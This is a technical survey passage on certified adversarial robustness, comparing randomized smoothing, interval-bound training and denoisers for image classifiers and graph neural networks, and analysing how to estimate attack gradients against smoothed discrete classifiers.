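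Better tuning probably doesn't explain all of it, though. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues attacked the noise-only models and found that their accuracy under attack was lower than SmoothAdv's certified accuracy, so SmoothAdv had made the classifier more robust, not just easier to certify.

Extra training data helped too, mainly at small radii. Pretraining on ImageNet raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73% to 80% at radius 0.25 but left it at 38% at radius 1.0.

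### Two variants that worked less well

Salman and colleagues compared SmoothAdv with ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier. One variant trained on the adversarial images directly, and another added noise to them after the attack. Both gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv. All three methods used two attack steps and one noise sample, so SmoothAdv's advantage over the variant with added noise seems to come from including the noise during the attack. A smoothed classifier predicts by vote over noisy copies of an image, so a change that fools the network on the clean image may have little effect once noise is added.

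They also tried an attack that needs no gradient of the network. It uses an identity known as Stein's lemma:

$$\nabla_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[F(x+\delta)_y\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\Big[\frac{\delta}{\sigma^2}\,F(x+\delta)_y\Big]$$

The attacker draws noise vectors, multiplies each by the network's probability for the correct class on the image with that noise added, and averages the results. This average points toward images that the network classifies correctly with more confidence, so the attacker moves the image in the opposite direction. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, and it works even if the network returns only a class. The gradient estimate in SmoothAdv needs probabilities, and it is slightly biased because it takes the log of an average over a small sample.

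In practice, the gradient-free attack was weak. Salman and colleagues suspected that its gradient estimates vary too much, and a rough calculation supports them. On CIFAR-10, one noise sample can contribute a vector of length about $55/\sigma$, while the true gradient is never longer than $0.4/\sigma$. Averaging 128 samples reduces the random part by a factor of about 11, to as much as $5/\sigma$, which can still be much larger than the gradient. Salman and colleagues note that similar estimators exist for other kinds of noise.

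### Certificates from network bounds

A verifier can also certify a network without adding noise, by calculating bounds on its outputs for all allowed inputs. Each pixel value can usually change independently by up to a fixed amount, such as 2/255. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed in 2018 how to train a network using such bounds. Their best single network on CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of 53.9% for changes of up to 2/255.

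The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a range of values through each layer instead of a single number. The ranges are often too wide. Suppose an input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, one layer copies it into two units, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but IBP treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Exact verifiers avoid them by splitting the problem into cases, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

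*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared training methods using the same network and verifier, with careful tuning. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results. SABR and MTL-IBP both combine attacks with IBP.

| Allowed change | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% |
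| 2/255 | SABR | 77.9% | 65.6% | 63.6% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |

The adversarially trained network resisted attacks best at 2/255, yet the verifier certified almost none of its predictions. The "about 0%" means that the verifier certified none of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds per image. Ten images is a small sample, but the result was the same on all three datasets in the benchmark. Many of the uncertified predictions may still be robust.

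The likely cause is the number of cases the verifier must check. The networks use ReLU units, which output 0 for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. A unit is unstable if some allowed change to the image can switch it on or off, and each unstable unit can require the verifier to consider two cases. Adversarial training reduces the share of unstable units, but training on bounds reduces it much further. On handwritten digits, IBP left about a third as many unstable units as a strong form of adversarial training.

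Adversarial training can underestimate the worst-case loss. Interval bound propagation (IBP) training instead minimizes an upper bound on that loss, which may be far above the true value. Lowering this bound restricts the network so heavily that it classifies clean images less accurately. Training with tighter bounds usually produces worse networks than IBP does, apparently because the loss then changes too abruptly with the weights.

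Mixing attacks and bounds works better. MTL-IBP simply takes a weighted average of the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\tau)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PGD}} + \tau\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}$$

SABR runs an attack, then applies interval bound propagation (IBP) to a small box around the resulting adversarial image. Neither SABR's loss nor MTL-IBP's is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificates are still valid because a separate verifier checks the trained network. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was about eight percentage points higher than that of IBP alone, and its clean accuracy was also higher. At 8/255, it improved clean accuracy by almost six points but hardly changed certified accuracy.

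According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all the best current methods of this kind combine adversarial training with IBP. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) also uses adversarial training to create a teacher network. A student network trains on bounds while learning to produce internal features similar to the teacher's on attacked images. This improved the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, and the student's certified robustness far exceeded the teacher's. The method depended on having a robust teacher.

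Smoothing can also certify these pixel-by-pixel changes, because a Euclidean radius of 0.435 covers every change of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The best SmoothAdv model in 2019 certified 68.2% this way, more than any network in the table. However, its guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty, and some of the candidate models had extra training data. At 8/255, the necessary radius is 1.74, where SmoothAdv certified only about 25%, so network bounds are clearly better there.

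### Average certified radius rewards easy inputs

Researchers often evaluated later methods for training smoothed classifiers by their average certified radius. This is the mean certified radius over all test images, with misclassified images counting as 0. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using it.

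The problem is that the radius grows very quickly as the vote share approaches 100%. Raising one image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much to the average radius as raising another's from 50% to 78%. An image with a vote share below 50% adds nothing, so a training method can neglect that image without lowering the average.

Sun and colleagues give an extreme example with two equally common classes. One classifier always returns the same class, so it is wrong half the time. Another classifies every image correctly, with a vote share of 90%. At $\sigma = 1$ with 100 noise samples per image, the second classifier has a higher average radius, 0.756 against 0.750. With 200 samples or more, the constant classifier has the higher average.

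The same bias appears in real models. On CIFAR-10, every specialized training method tested did worse than noise-only training at small radii and better at large ones. A method built to demonstrate this bias, which discards hard images during training and concentrates on easy ones, achieved the highest average certified radius on CIFAR-10.

The SmoothAdv results still stand despite this criticism, since Salman and colleagues reported certified accuracy at each radius. But the gains at larger radii come with lower clean accuracy. At $\sigma = 0.25$, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 32.4% to 47.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 81.3% to 73.4%. Noise-only training also did better in this comparison than in 2019. With four noisy copies per image, it certified 66.7% at radius 0.25, slightly more than SmoothAdv's 65.6%. Salman and colleagues had also tried lower noise levels,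 which may suit such a small radius better, so their original gain at that radius could still be partly real.

### Diffusion denoisers

The biggest change since 2019 has been to remove the noise before classifying the image. The proof still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier, and the classifier can be an ordinary pretrained one. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise, as the denoiser. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.5$, their method reaches a certified accuracy of 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0 without any adversarial training, compared with 49.4% and 43.3% for SmoothAdv. Their networks are also much larger, so the denoiser may not account for all of the improvement.

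Denoising can itself cause errors by changing an image's content. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) calls such images "hallucinated". Its method uses the classifier's confidence to identify them and fine-tunes mainly on the others. This gave the best results among denoising methods at the time, while updating only about 1% of the classifier's parameters.

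In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose a noise level for each image, whereas earlier methods usually fixed one level for all images. One smoothed model picks the level, and another classifies the image with it. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, because the certificate is valid only if the chosen noise level stays the same. With fine-tuning, a single system reached a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. A fixed level of $\sigma = 0.5$ certifies nothing at radius 2.0 with the 10,000 noise samples they used.

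Smoothing still takes a lot of computation. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, used 2,000 runs of the network per ImageNet image to certify 56.1% of images at the small radius of 0.14. They cite a verification method that needs one run but certifies only 35.0%. Their own alternative also reduces the certification step to one run, but its guarantee is weaker because it limits how often the system wrongly approves a changed prediction across many inputs, without guaranteeing any particular one. Lin and colleagues save time by estimating the vote share from a linear approximation of how noise affects the network. Their confidence interval covers the sampling error but not the approximation error, so the radius is less secure than one from real votes.

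### Does adversarial training still add certified accuracy?

Adversarial training still improves certified accuracy at medium and large radii, though it usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$. Consistency training penalizes the network when its predictions on different noisy copies of an image disagree, without using an attack.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.25 |
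|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-only training | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 15.9% |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 26.0% |
| Consistency training | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 29.1% |
| Easy images and adversarial noise | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 34.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser, no fine-tuning | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 19.5% |

The diffusion denoiser has the best clean accuracy, but it falls behind SmoothAdv as the radius grows. The denoiser's figures come from 10,000 noise samples per image instead of 100,000, which makes little difference at radius 1.0 and somewhat more at 1.25.

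The row for easy images is the method that Sun and colleagues built to expose the weakness of the average radius. It also includes a form of adversarial training that attacks the noise instead of the image, rotating each noise vector without changing its length until the network makes a mistake. In their tests, adding this step raised certified accuracy from 32.4% to 38.9% at radius 1.0 and from 16.7% to 29.0% at radius 1.5, but lowered clean accuracy from 68.5% to 59.3%. This is the clearest evidence that the attack itself contributes, because the rest of the training stayed the same. A year later, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* still used a model from this work as its specialist for large radii.

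Adversarial training can also improve denoising methods. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) observed in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that a diffusion model slightly misjudges the noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. They used a procedure like PGD to find noise that makes the denoised images as misleading as possible, then trained the classifier on those images. This significantly improved certified accuracy on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and set new records for changes measured by Euclidean distance.

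Training can also achieve such gains without an attack. In the table, consistency training slightly outperforms SmoothAdv at all three radii. With heavier noise ($\sigma = 1$), SmoothAdv was ahead at large radii, certifying 18.4% at radius 2.0 compared with 16.6% for consistency training. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) offers another method without attacks, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify a change in its input.

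## Does adversarial training raise certified robustness on discrete data?

Training for robustness raises certified robustness when an attacker changes words or other binary features, but the evidence is less clear for changes to a graph's links. Adversarially trained GNNs have reached much higher certified accuracy than ordinary ones. However, the experiments changed several things at once, and a model can do well in them by making little use of the links. Large gains have also been reported for a newer method that repairs noisy graphs and doesn't use any attack.

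### When the attack is exact

Adversarial training directly improves the certificate in one simple case, where an attacker on the toy malware detector can only add features to an app. The worst attack adds the features with the most negative weights, so the score after this attack is also a certificate. Training on the attacked apps improves this score.

The malicious app in the earlier example scored 3, and its certificate covered the addition of two features with a weight of −1 each. If training shrinks these weights to −0.5, the certificate covers five additions, which still leave a score of 0.5. The drawback is that innocent features count for less in an app's favor, as also happens with detectors whose score can never fall when an app gains features.

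Adversarial training does not guarantee that a neural network is robust, because the attack used in training may miss the worst combination of features. In 2016, Grosse and colleagues retrained their Android malware detectors on adversarial examples and reported promising results, but they measured only resistance to an attack, not certified robustness.

### Training against a bound

Zügner and Günnemann avoided this problem in 2019 by training GNNs against a bound on the worst case. Their certificate covers changes to the words of papers, with one budget for the whole graph and another for each paper. For a paper with the label $y^*$ and a rival subject $y$, they look for the smallest lead that any allowed attack can leave:

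$$m(y) = \min_{\tilde{X} \in \mathcal{B}(X)} \big[f(\tilde{X})_{y^*} - f(\tilde{X})_{y}\big]$$

Here $\tilde{X}$ holds the changed words and $f$ gives the network's scores. If $m(y)$ is positive for every rival subject, no allowed attack can change the label.

The exact minimum is too hard to compute, so the method relaxes the problem by letting each word take any value between 0 and 1 and replacing each ReLU unit with a range of possible outputs. For example, if a unit's input can lie between −1 and 1, an input of 0 normally gives 0, but the relaxed unit can return anything from 0 to 0.5. Both changes give the attacker more options, so the relaxed minimum is never higher than the true one, and a positive value still proves robustness.

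The method can handle changes to words because the links stay fixed. Each layer then multiplies its input by constants, and only the ReLU units make the network nonlinear. If the attacker could also change links, the network would multiply variable link strengths together across layers, and the same relaxation would no longer apply.

Zügner and Günnemann avoid having to solve the relaxed problem exactly by using its dual, a companion problem in which every valid solution gives a lower bound on $m(y)$. This bound is quick to compute and has a gradient with respect to the network's weights, so training can raise it. Their loss trains the network toward a large guaranteed lead on labeled papers and a smaller one on unlabeled papers, where the network's own prediction is used as the label.

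Robust training made GNNs up to four times as robust, with little effect on accuracy. Some of the gain could come from the networks becoming easier to verify, since the training improves the same bound that the evaluation uses. That can't be the whole explanation, because before robust training, attacks had succeeded on many of the nodes that the certificate couldn't certify as robust.

Bojchevski and colleagues cite this work and that of Wong and Kolter as evidence that training on adversarial examples improves certified robustness. But both methods train on a bound rather than on examples found by an attack. The difference matters because, on images, networks trained only with PGD resisted attacks well, but a verifier could certify almost none of their predictions.

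Bojchevski and colleagues also compared the convex certificate with their smoothing certificate on word changes in Cora-ML. Theirs certified slightly more papers against deletions and fewer against additions. The comparison is approximate because the convex certificate applies to an ordinary GCN and theirs to a smoothed one.

### Training on noisy inputs

The simplest way to train a smoothed classifier for robustness is to add the smoothing noise during training. Bojchevski and colleagues tested this with a GCN on Cora-ML, using word noise with $p_+ = 0.01$ and $p_- = 0.6$. Training on noisy words consistently gave a higher certified ratio than training on clean ones.

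They also tried the training objective that Salman and colleagues used for images, which averages the network's probabilities over several noisy copies before computing the loss. They tested between 1 and 100 copies per step. The differences were small, and a single copy worked best. They suggest this is because a change to a graph can affect many predictions, whereas a change to an image affects only one.

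The loss may also be part of the reason. Suppose a network gives the correct subject a probability of 0.99 on nine noisy copies and 0.01 on the tenth. The average probability is 0.89, so the loss is only 0.11, and training does little to correct the error on the tenth copy. Computing a loss for each copy and then averaging gives 0.47, almost all of it from the tenth copy. Certificates for several changes often require more than 95% of the votes, so an error on one copy in ten can prevent certification.

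This result doesn't show that adversarial training would fail for smoothed discrete classifiers, because the experiment had no attacker. In Salman and colleagues' method, the extra copies also help the attacker find a better adversarial example. The experiment also covered only words, and links are harder to certify.

### Memorizing the clean graph

A more basic problem is that most early results on adversarial training for graphs come from a transductive setting, in which the training graph already includes the test nodes and their edges, and only the test labels are hidden. Gosch and colleagues show that a model in this setting can be perfectly robust without having learned how to resist attacks.

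A model can store the clean graph during training and use it in place of any changed graph it receives later. Its accuracy under attack then equals its accuracy on the clean graph, whatever the attacker does. Gosch and colleagues prove that this is an optimal solution to the adversarial training problem if the underlying GNN makes as few errors as possible on the clean graph. However, the model can't classify a node added after training, such as a new paper in a citation graph, because the stored copy doesn't contain it.

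A less obvious version of this trick occurred in real models. Several studies combined adversarial training with self-training, which trains a model on the labeled papers, uses its predictions as labels for the rest, and then trains a new model on the full set. In the transductive setting, the full set includes the test papers, so the new model can learn the predictions made on the clean graph and repeat them when the graph changes.

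Gosch and colleagues repeated the adversarial training that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2019 and found that most of the gain came from self-training. Without self-training, adversarial training sometimes reduced robustness. They then trained a more flexible model, GPRGNN, on Cora, another citation network, using self-training and adversarial training with a very strong attack. Its accuracy was 82.0% on the clean graph and 81.7% after PGD made as many changes as the graph had links. The model had learned to match each paper's words to the label that self-training assigned it.

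Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier studies of adversarial training, all of which used the transductive setting. Zügner and Günnemann's robust training also used the unlabeled papers in a single graph, so their gain might be smaller on new papers. Their certificates are still valid for the papers they cover.

### Certified accuracy on new papers

Gosch and colleagues therefore moved to an inductive setting, in which the test papers are absent from the training graph, so self-training could no longer reveal the answers for them. They held out 10% of the papers for testing, used 20 labeled papers per subject for training, and kept the rest in the training graph without labels.

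During adversarial training, they ran a 20-step attack on the current model before each update, changing up to 20% of the links. They used either PRBCD, which limits only the total number of changes, or LRBCD, which also limits the changes at each paper. After training, they smoothed the models with $p_+ = 0.01$ and $p_- = 0.6$ on the links, and certified them with 100,000 samples at 95% confidence.

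The table shows certified accuracy at three added links, before and after adversarial training with LRBCD.

| Model | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1.7% → 12.4% | 12.3% → 10.6% | 8.8% → 9.5% |
| GAT | 0.0% → 3.1% | 0.8% → 24.4% | 4.6% → 20.4% |
| APPNP | 32.9% → 43.0% | 41.2% → 42.5% | 42.6% → 47.8% |
| GPRGNN | 44.1% → 69.1% | 37.7% → 67.5% | 47.4% → 74.1% |
| ChebNetII | 57.3% → 64.0% | 59.1% → 51.0% | 61.3% → 71.6% |

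GPRGNN improved by 25 to 30 percentage points on every dataset. The other models improved less consistently; the GCN improved on Citeseer but not noticeably on the other two datasets, and ChebNetII got worse on Cora. Each figure is an average over only three random splits, so differences of a few points mean little.

The choice of model mattered more than adversarial training. On Citeseer, replacing a GCN with GPRGNN raised certified accuracy from 1.7% to 44.1% without adversarial training. Soft Median GDC, a defense that limits the influence of unusual neighbors, reached 62.0%, also without adversarial training. This was only seven points below the adversarially trained GPRGNN.

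GPRGNN's advantage comes from how it combines words and links. It first computes scores for each paper from the paper's words alone, then mixes in the scores of other papers:

$$\operatorname{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{10} \gamma_k\, \hat{A}^k H\Big)$$

$H$ holds the scores computed from the words, and $\hat{A}^k$ spreads them $k$ steps through the graph. Training sets the weights $\gamma_k$, which control how much the links affect the output. If only $\gamma_0$ is nonzero, the links have no effect. A GCN can't learn to exclude the links this way, because each layer mixes neighbors in a fixed way.

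### How much of the gain comes from the attack?

The gain from 44.1% to 69.1% combines the effects of adversarial training and self-training, because only the adversarially trained models used self-training. Self-training no longer leaks test labels here, but it still gives the model many more examples to learn from.

Gosch and colleagues separated the effects of self-training and adversarial training only for accuracy under attack. When LRBCD changed 25% of the links on Citeseer, an ordinary GPRGNN was 50.8% accurate. Self-training alone raised this to 63.7%, about two-thirds of the total improvement, and adding adversarial training raised it to 70.1%. For the GCN, the figures were 45.3%, 54.5% and 56.2%, so adversarial training added less than two points. The split could be different for certified accuracy.

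Part of the gain probably also comes from tolerance of noise. The training procedure that Gosch and colleagues describe doesn't add smoothing noise to the graph, and clean training graphs don't expose a GNN to anything like it. The noise is so heavy that, on a network the size of Citeseer (about 2,100 papers), it gives the average paper 21 random links and leaves it between one and two real ones.

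The effect appears even before any attack. The next table compares each model's accuracy on the clean Citeseer graph with its certified accuracy after smoothing.

| Model | Accuracy without smoothing | Certified, no changes | Certified, three additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0% | 38.3% | 1.7% |
| GCN, trained with LRBCD | 71.8% | 35.3% | 12.4% |
| GPRGNN | 74.2% | 56.2% | 44.1% |
| GPRGNN, trained with LRBCD | 73.7% | 72.3% | 69.1% |
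| GPRGNN, trained with PRBCD | 72.6% | 71.2% | 70.7% |
| Soft Median GDC | 72.9% | 63.5% | 62.0% |

The GPRGNN trained with LRBCD was 16 points ahead of the ordinary one with no changes to the graph, and 25 points ahead at three additions. Most of its advantage was therefore present without any attack, and training on noisy graphs might have provided some of it with less computation.

For the GCN, by contrast, adversarial training slightly lowered certified accuracy with no changes but raised it at three additions, so some of its votes must have become more decisive. At these noise rates, certifying a prediction against one added link requires a vote share of 82.5%, and certifying it against two requires 98.6%. This explains why the ordinary GCN's certified accuracy fell from 15.6% at one addition to 1.9% at two.

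### The advantage of ignoring links

Changing links can't affect the predictions of a classifier that uses only a paper's words. Its votes are unanimous under any noise on the links, so its certified accuracy is the same at every radius that the number of samples allows. High certified accuracy against link changes is therefore impressive only if it exceeds the accuracy possible from the words alone. Gosch and colleagues include no word-only model in their certified results, so we can't tell how much of the 69.1% depends on the graph.

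The GPRGNN trained with PRBCD behaves much like a word-only model. Its certified accuracy is only half a point lower for three additions than for no changes. Gosch and colleagues found that it mostly uses the learned weights $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$. After two steps through the graph, much of a paper's information has gone to its neighbors and come back, so both weights mainly draw on the paper's own words. The learned weights resembled those other researchers had found for graphs whose links carry no useful information.

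Training with LRBCD produced a model that still used information from neighboring nodes. Its certified accuracy was slightly lower at three additions than that of the model trained with PRBCD, and fell faster as the number of changes grew. A ranking by certified accuracy alone would therefore favor the PRBCD model, but Gosch and colleagues prefer the LRBCD model because a GNN that disregards the graph has little purpose.

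These experiments also do not show what training against the smoothed classifier would achieve. The attacks changed the graph to fool the base classifier on a single graph, without taking into account its predictions on random variations of that graph. Salman and colleagues had trained image classifiers with the equivalent attacks, and certified accuracy was noticeably lower than when they attacked the averaged prediction.

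### Repairing the noisy graph

*AuditVotes* improves smoothed GNNs without training on attacks. Its main idea is to add a denoiser, meant to restore the graph after the noise has changed its links and before it reaches the GNN. Diffusion denoisers do something similar for images, and in both cases the usual robustness proof still applies.

The denoiser relies on the words, which this noise doesn't touch. It gives every pair of papers a similarity score $I$. The simplest version divides the number of words two papers share by the number that appear in either. The most successful version, SimAug, learns which words matter by predicting the links in the training graph. The denoiser then removes links between dissimilar papers and adds links between very similar ones:

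$$A' = A \circ (I > \tau) + (A = 0) \circ (I > \xi)$$

$A$ is the noisy adjacency matrix, $A'$ is the repaired one, and $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Each condition in parentheses gives 1 where it holds and 0 elsewhere. The thresholds $\tau$ and $\xi$ depend on how many links the noise is expected to add and remove. Because the scores depend only on the papers' words, the denoiser also works for papers that weren't in the training graph.

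Denoising makes it practical to use much heavier noise, which can certify many more additions. With $p_+ = 0.2$ and $p_- = 0.6$, a link an attacker adds would also appear in 20% of the variations of the original graph. A vote share of about 98% is enough to certify 20 additions. At the rates Gosch and colleagues used, even a unanimous vote among their 100,000 samples could certify only about six.

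The second part of *AuditVotes* is a filter that discards votes when the GNN has low confidence in its prediction. The table shows certified accuracy on Citeseer in an inductive setting, with 10,000 samples. The column for deletions uses noise that only removes links, with $p_- = 0.8$.

| Method | 20 additions | 20 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing alone | 14.7% | 51.7% |
| With the filter | 14.7% | 61.3% |
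| With denoising (SimAug) | 70.9% | 60.8% |
| With both | 72.6% | 65.9% |

The increase from 14.7% to 72.6% doesn't measure an improvement over a working classifier, because the smoothed GCN had already failed before the attack. Its certified accuracy was also 14.7% with no changes. With six subjects, that is about what one would expect if the classifier gave every paper the same label. The noise gives each paper over 400 random links, so every paper's neighborhood looks like an average of the whole network. The result does show that denoising lets a GNN handle noise that it otherwise can't.

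The 72.6% also stays constant from no changes up to 20 additions, as it would for a classifier that reads only words. The denoiser's formula helps explain this. As long as $\xi$ is above $\tau$, the denoiser always links pairs that score above $\xi$ and never links pairs that score $\tau$ or less, so an attacker can influence only the pairs in between. The words therefore determine much of the repaired graph. The main comparison in *AuditVotes* again has no word-only model.

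The results for deletions are more informative because smoothing alone works reasonably well against them. Denoising raised certified accuracy at 20 deletions by nine points. Accuracy still fell from 73.8%, with no changes, to 60.8%, so this version clearly does depend on the links.

Denoising also helped GNNCert, which votes over fixed groups of links without random noise. On Cora-ML, certified accuracy against seven changed links rose from 65.1% to 74.2%. Denoising adds little computation. Training the denoiser took less than 20 seconds, whereas adversarial training runs a new attack before every update.

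### A flaw in the vote filter

The filter's results are less reliable. *AuditVotes* presents a theorem that the certificate remains valid for any filter that uses only the noisy graph. The theorem applies the usual calculation to each class's share of the remaining votes, a shortcut that Khilji and colleagues found unsafe with Gaussian noise. The shortcut can fail here too, because an attack can change which votes remain.

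Suppose an attacker wants to add one particular link to a graph, and we sample 1,000 random variations of the graph with $p_+ = 0.2$ and $p_- = 0.6$. The noise itself adds this link in 200 of them. Suppose also that the GNN answers correctly in the 800 variations without the link and wrongly in the 200 with it. The filter keeps all 200 wrong votes but only 60% of the correct ones, perhaps because the GNN is less confident when another link is missing. That leaves 480 correct votes and 200 wrong ones, so the correct class has 70.6% of the remaining votes. Certification against one addition requires 66.7% at these rates, so the calculation certifies the prediction.

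After the attack, the link is present in 400 variations and absent from 600. The filter keeps 360 correct votes and 400 wrong ones, so the prediction changes despite the certificate. This example meets the theorem's conditions, so the theorem doesn't hold for every filter.

The problem hardly affects the main result for additions, since denoising alone reaches 70.9%. It matters more for deletions, where the filter appeared to add almost ten points to ordinary smoothing. Some or all of those extra certificates may be correct, but the theorem doesn't prove that they are.

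## Why is it hard to find adversarial examples for a smoothed discrete classifier?

The training methods tested so far on discrete data either attack the base classifier or use no attack. On images, attacking the smoothed classifier during training worked better than attacking the base classifier, so it makes sense to try the same for graphs and binary features. The attacker then has to work out how each possible flip would change a vote over random variations of the input, which is hard mainly because the noise rarely produces the links an attacker might want to add.

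### The open problem

Let $p_y(x)$ be the share of random variations of $x$ that the base classifier assigns to class $y$. An adversarial example for the smoothed classifier $g$ is an input $\tilde{x}$ in the perturbation set with $g(\tilde{x}) \neq g(x)$, meaning that a different class wins the vote. Adversarial training needs slightly less than this. The attacker looks for the allowed input with the smallest vote share for the correct class,

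$$\min_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{B}(x)} p_y(\tilde{x})$$

and training can learn from this input even if the correct class still wins narrowly. But the search has to be cheap, because the weights change with every update and the attack must then start again.

In 2020, Bojchevski and colleagues wrote that they "leave it as future work to develop suitable techniques for finding adversarial examples" of the smoothed classifier. They didn't specify how strong or fast such a technique should be. Exhaustive search is impractical even if the attacker can change only one link, because repeating their 25-minute certification of Cora-ML for each of the 3.9 million possible changes would take almost 190 years.

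PGD's poor fit with discrete data, the reason they gave, only partly explains why adversarial examples are hard to find, because smoothing removes one of PGD's problems and adds another.

### Gaussian noise moves with the input

An attacker on an image classifier can make noisy copies of a photograph by adding fixed samples of Gaussian noise. Raising one pixel of the photograph by 0.01 then raises that pixel by 0.01 in every copy. The network's output changes slightly on each copy, and SmoothAdv relies on the slope of that change, which backpropagation gives.

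A random bit, by contrast, usually stays the same when its probability changes slightly. To draw a bit that is 1 with probability $q$, a computer can pick a random number between 0 and 1 and set the bit to 1 if the number is below $q$. Raising $q$ from 0.001 to 0.002 then changes the bit only if the random number lies between these two values. This adds a link to the graph in 1 of 1,000 samples and leaves the other 999 unchanged. The slope of each sampled bit with respect to $q$ is 0 almost everywhere, so the attacker can't follow a gradient from the votes back to the input.

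Replacing votes with the network's probabilities doesn't solve this, because the sampled graph still jumps.

### The effect of a single flip is exactly linear

The vote share itself changes smoothly, even though the samples don't. Let $q_i$ be the probability that entry $i$ is 1 after the noise. It equals $p_+$ if the entry was 0 in the input and $1 - p_-$ if it was 1. The vote share adds up the probabilities of all variations $z$ that the base classifier assigns to class $y$:

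$$p_y(x) = \sum_{z:\, f(z)=y}\ \prod_i q_i^{z_i}(1-q_i)^{1-z_i}$$

Each product contains either $q_i$ or $1 - q_i$, and never a higher power. If the other probabilities stay fixed, the vote share is therefore a straight line in $q_i$. Its slope is the difference between two vote shares:

$$\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial q_i} = \Pr\big(f(z)=y \mid z_i=1\big) - \Pr\big(f(z)=y \mid z_i=0\big)$$

Adding a link raises $q_i$ from $p_+$ to $1 - p_-$, so it changes the vote share by exactly $1 - p_+ - p_-$ times the slope. Deleting a link changes the vote share by the same formula with the opposite sign. For example, let $p_+ = 0.001$ and $p_- = 0.4$, and suppose the correct class gets 80% of the votes in variations without the link and 50% in variations with it. The slope is $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$, so adding the link lowers the vote share by about 0.18.

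Lee and colleagues use a special case of this in their formula for smoothed decision trees, but the argument holds for any base classifier. An ordinary GNN can have a loss like $s - 2s^2$, where the slope at the start of a flip has the wrong sign. A smoothed classifier's vote share can't curve this way, so its exact gradient would rank all single flips correctly.

Interactions between flips remain. If $D_i$ and $D_j$ are the slopes for two absent links and $c = 1 - p_+ - p_-$, adding both changes the vote share by

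$$c\,(D_i + D_j) + c^2 D_{ij}$$

where $D_{ij}$ measures how much the effect of one link depends on the presence of the other. This last term can dominate. Suppose the correct class has 77% of the votes, and the base classifier always answers wrongly when two particular new links are both present. At the same noise rates, adding either link alone lowers the vote share by less than 0.05 percentage points, because the noise almost never supplies the other one. Adding both puts them together in 36% of the variations and lowers the vote share to 49%. An attacker who chooses one link at a time would have no reason to pick either.

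### Estimating the slope from votes

The exact slope is out of reach because the sum covers far too many variations, but an attacker can estimate it from random samples. Differentiating the product gives

$$\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial q_i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}[f(z)=y]\ \frac{z_i - q_i}{q_i(1-q_i)}\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[f(z)=y]$ is 1 for a vote for class $y$ and 0 for any other vote. Averaging the expression in brackets over samples is known as the score-function estimator, or REINFORCE. The fraction equals $1/q_i$ for samples that contain the link and $-1/(1-q_i)$ for the rest, so the estimator essentially compares the votes in samples with the link to those in samples without it.

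This estimator is unbiased, and it works for any base classifier because it uses only the votes. The same samples can be used for every possible flip. The estimator is the discrete counterpart of the gradient-free attack that Salman and colleagues tried on images. That attack was weak, probably because its estimates varied too much.

The plain estimator is also affected by chance variation in how many samples contain the link. If a link appears in about 1,000 samples and the vote share is 90%, the standard error is 0.030. Subtracting the overall vote share from each vote before averaging reduces the standard error to 0.0095. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) describes several estimators of this kind that use such a "baseline".

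Even with this correction, the estimate's accuracy is limited by the number of samples in which the entry takes its rarer value. The table shows this for a million samples on Cora-ML. Its standard errors are for a vote share of 50%, where they are largest, and apply before multiplying by $1 - p_+ - p_-$.

| Possible change | Candidates | Samples with the rarer value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
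| Add a link, $p_+ = 0.00002$ | 3.9 million | 20 | 0.11 |
| Add a link, $p_+ = 0.001$ | 3.9 million | 1,000 | 0.016 |
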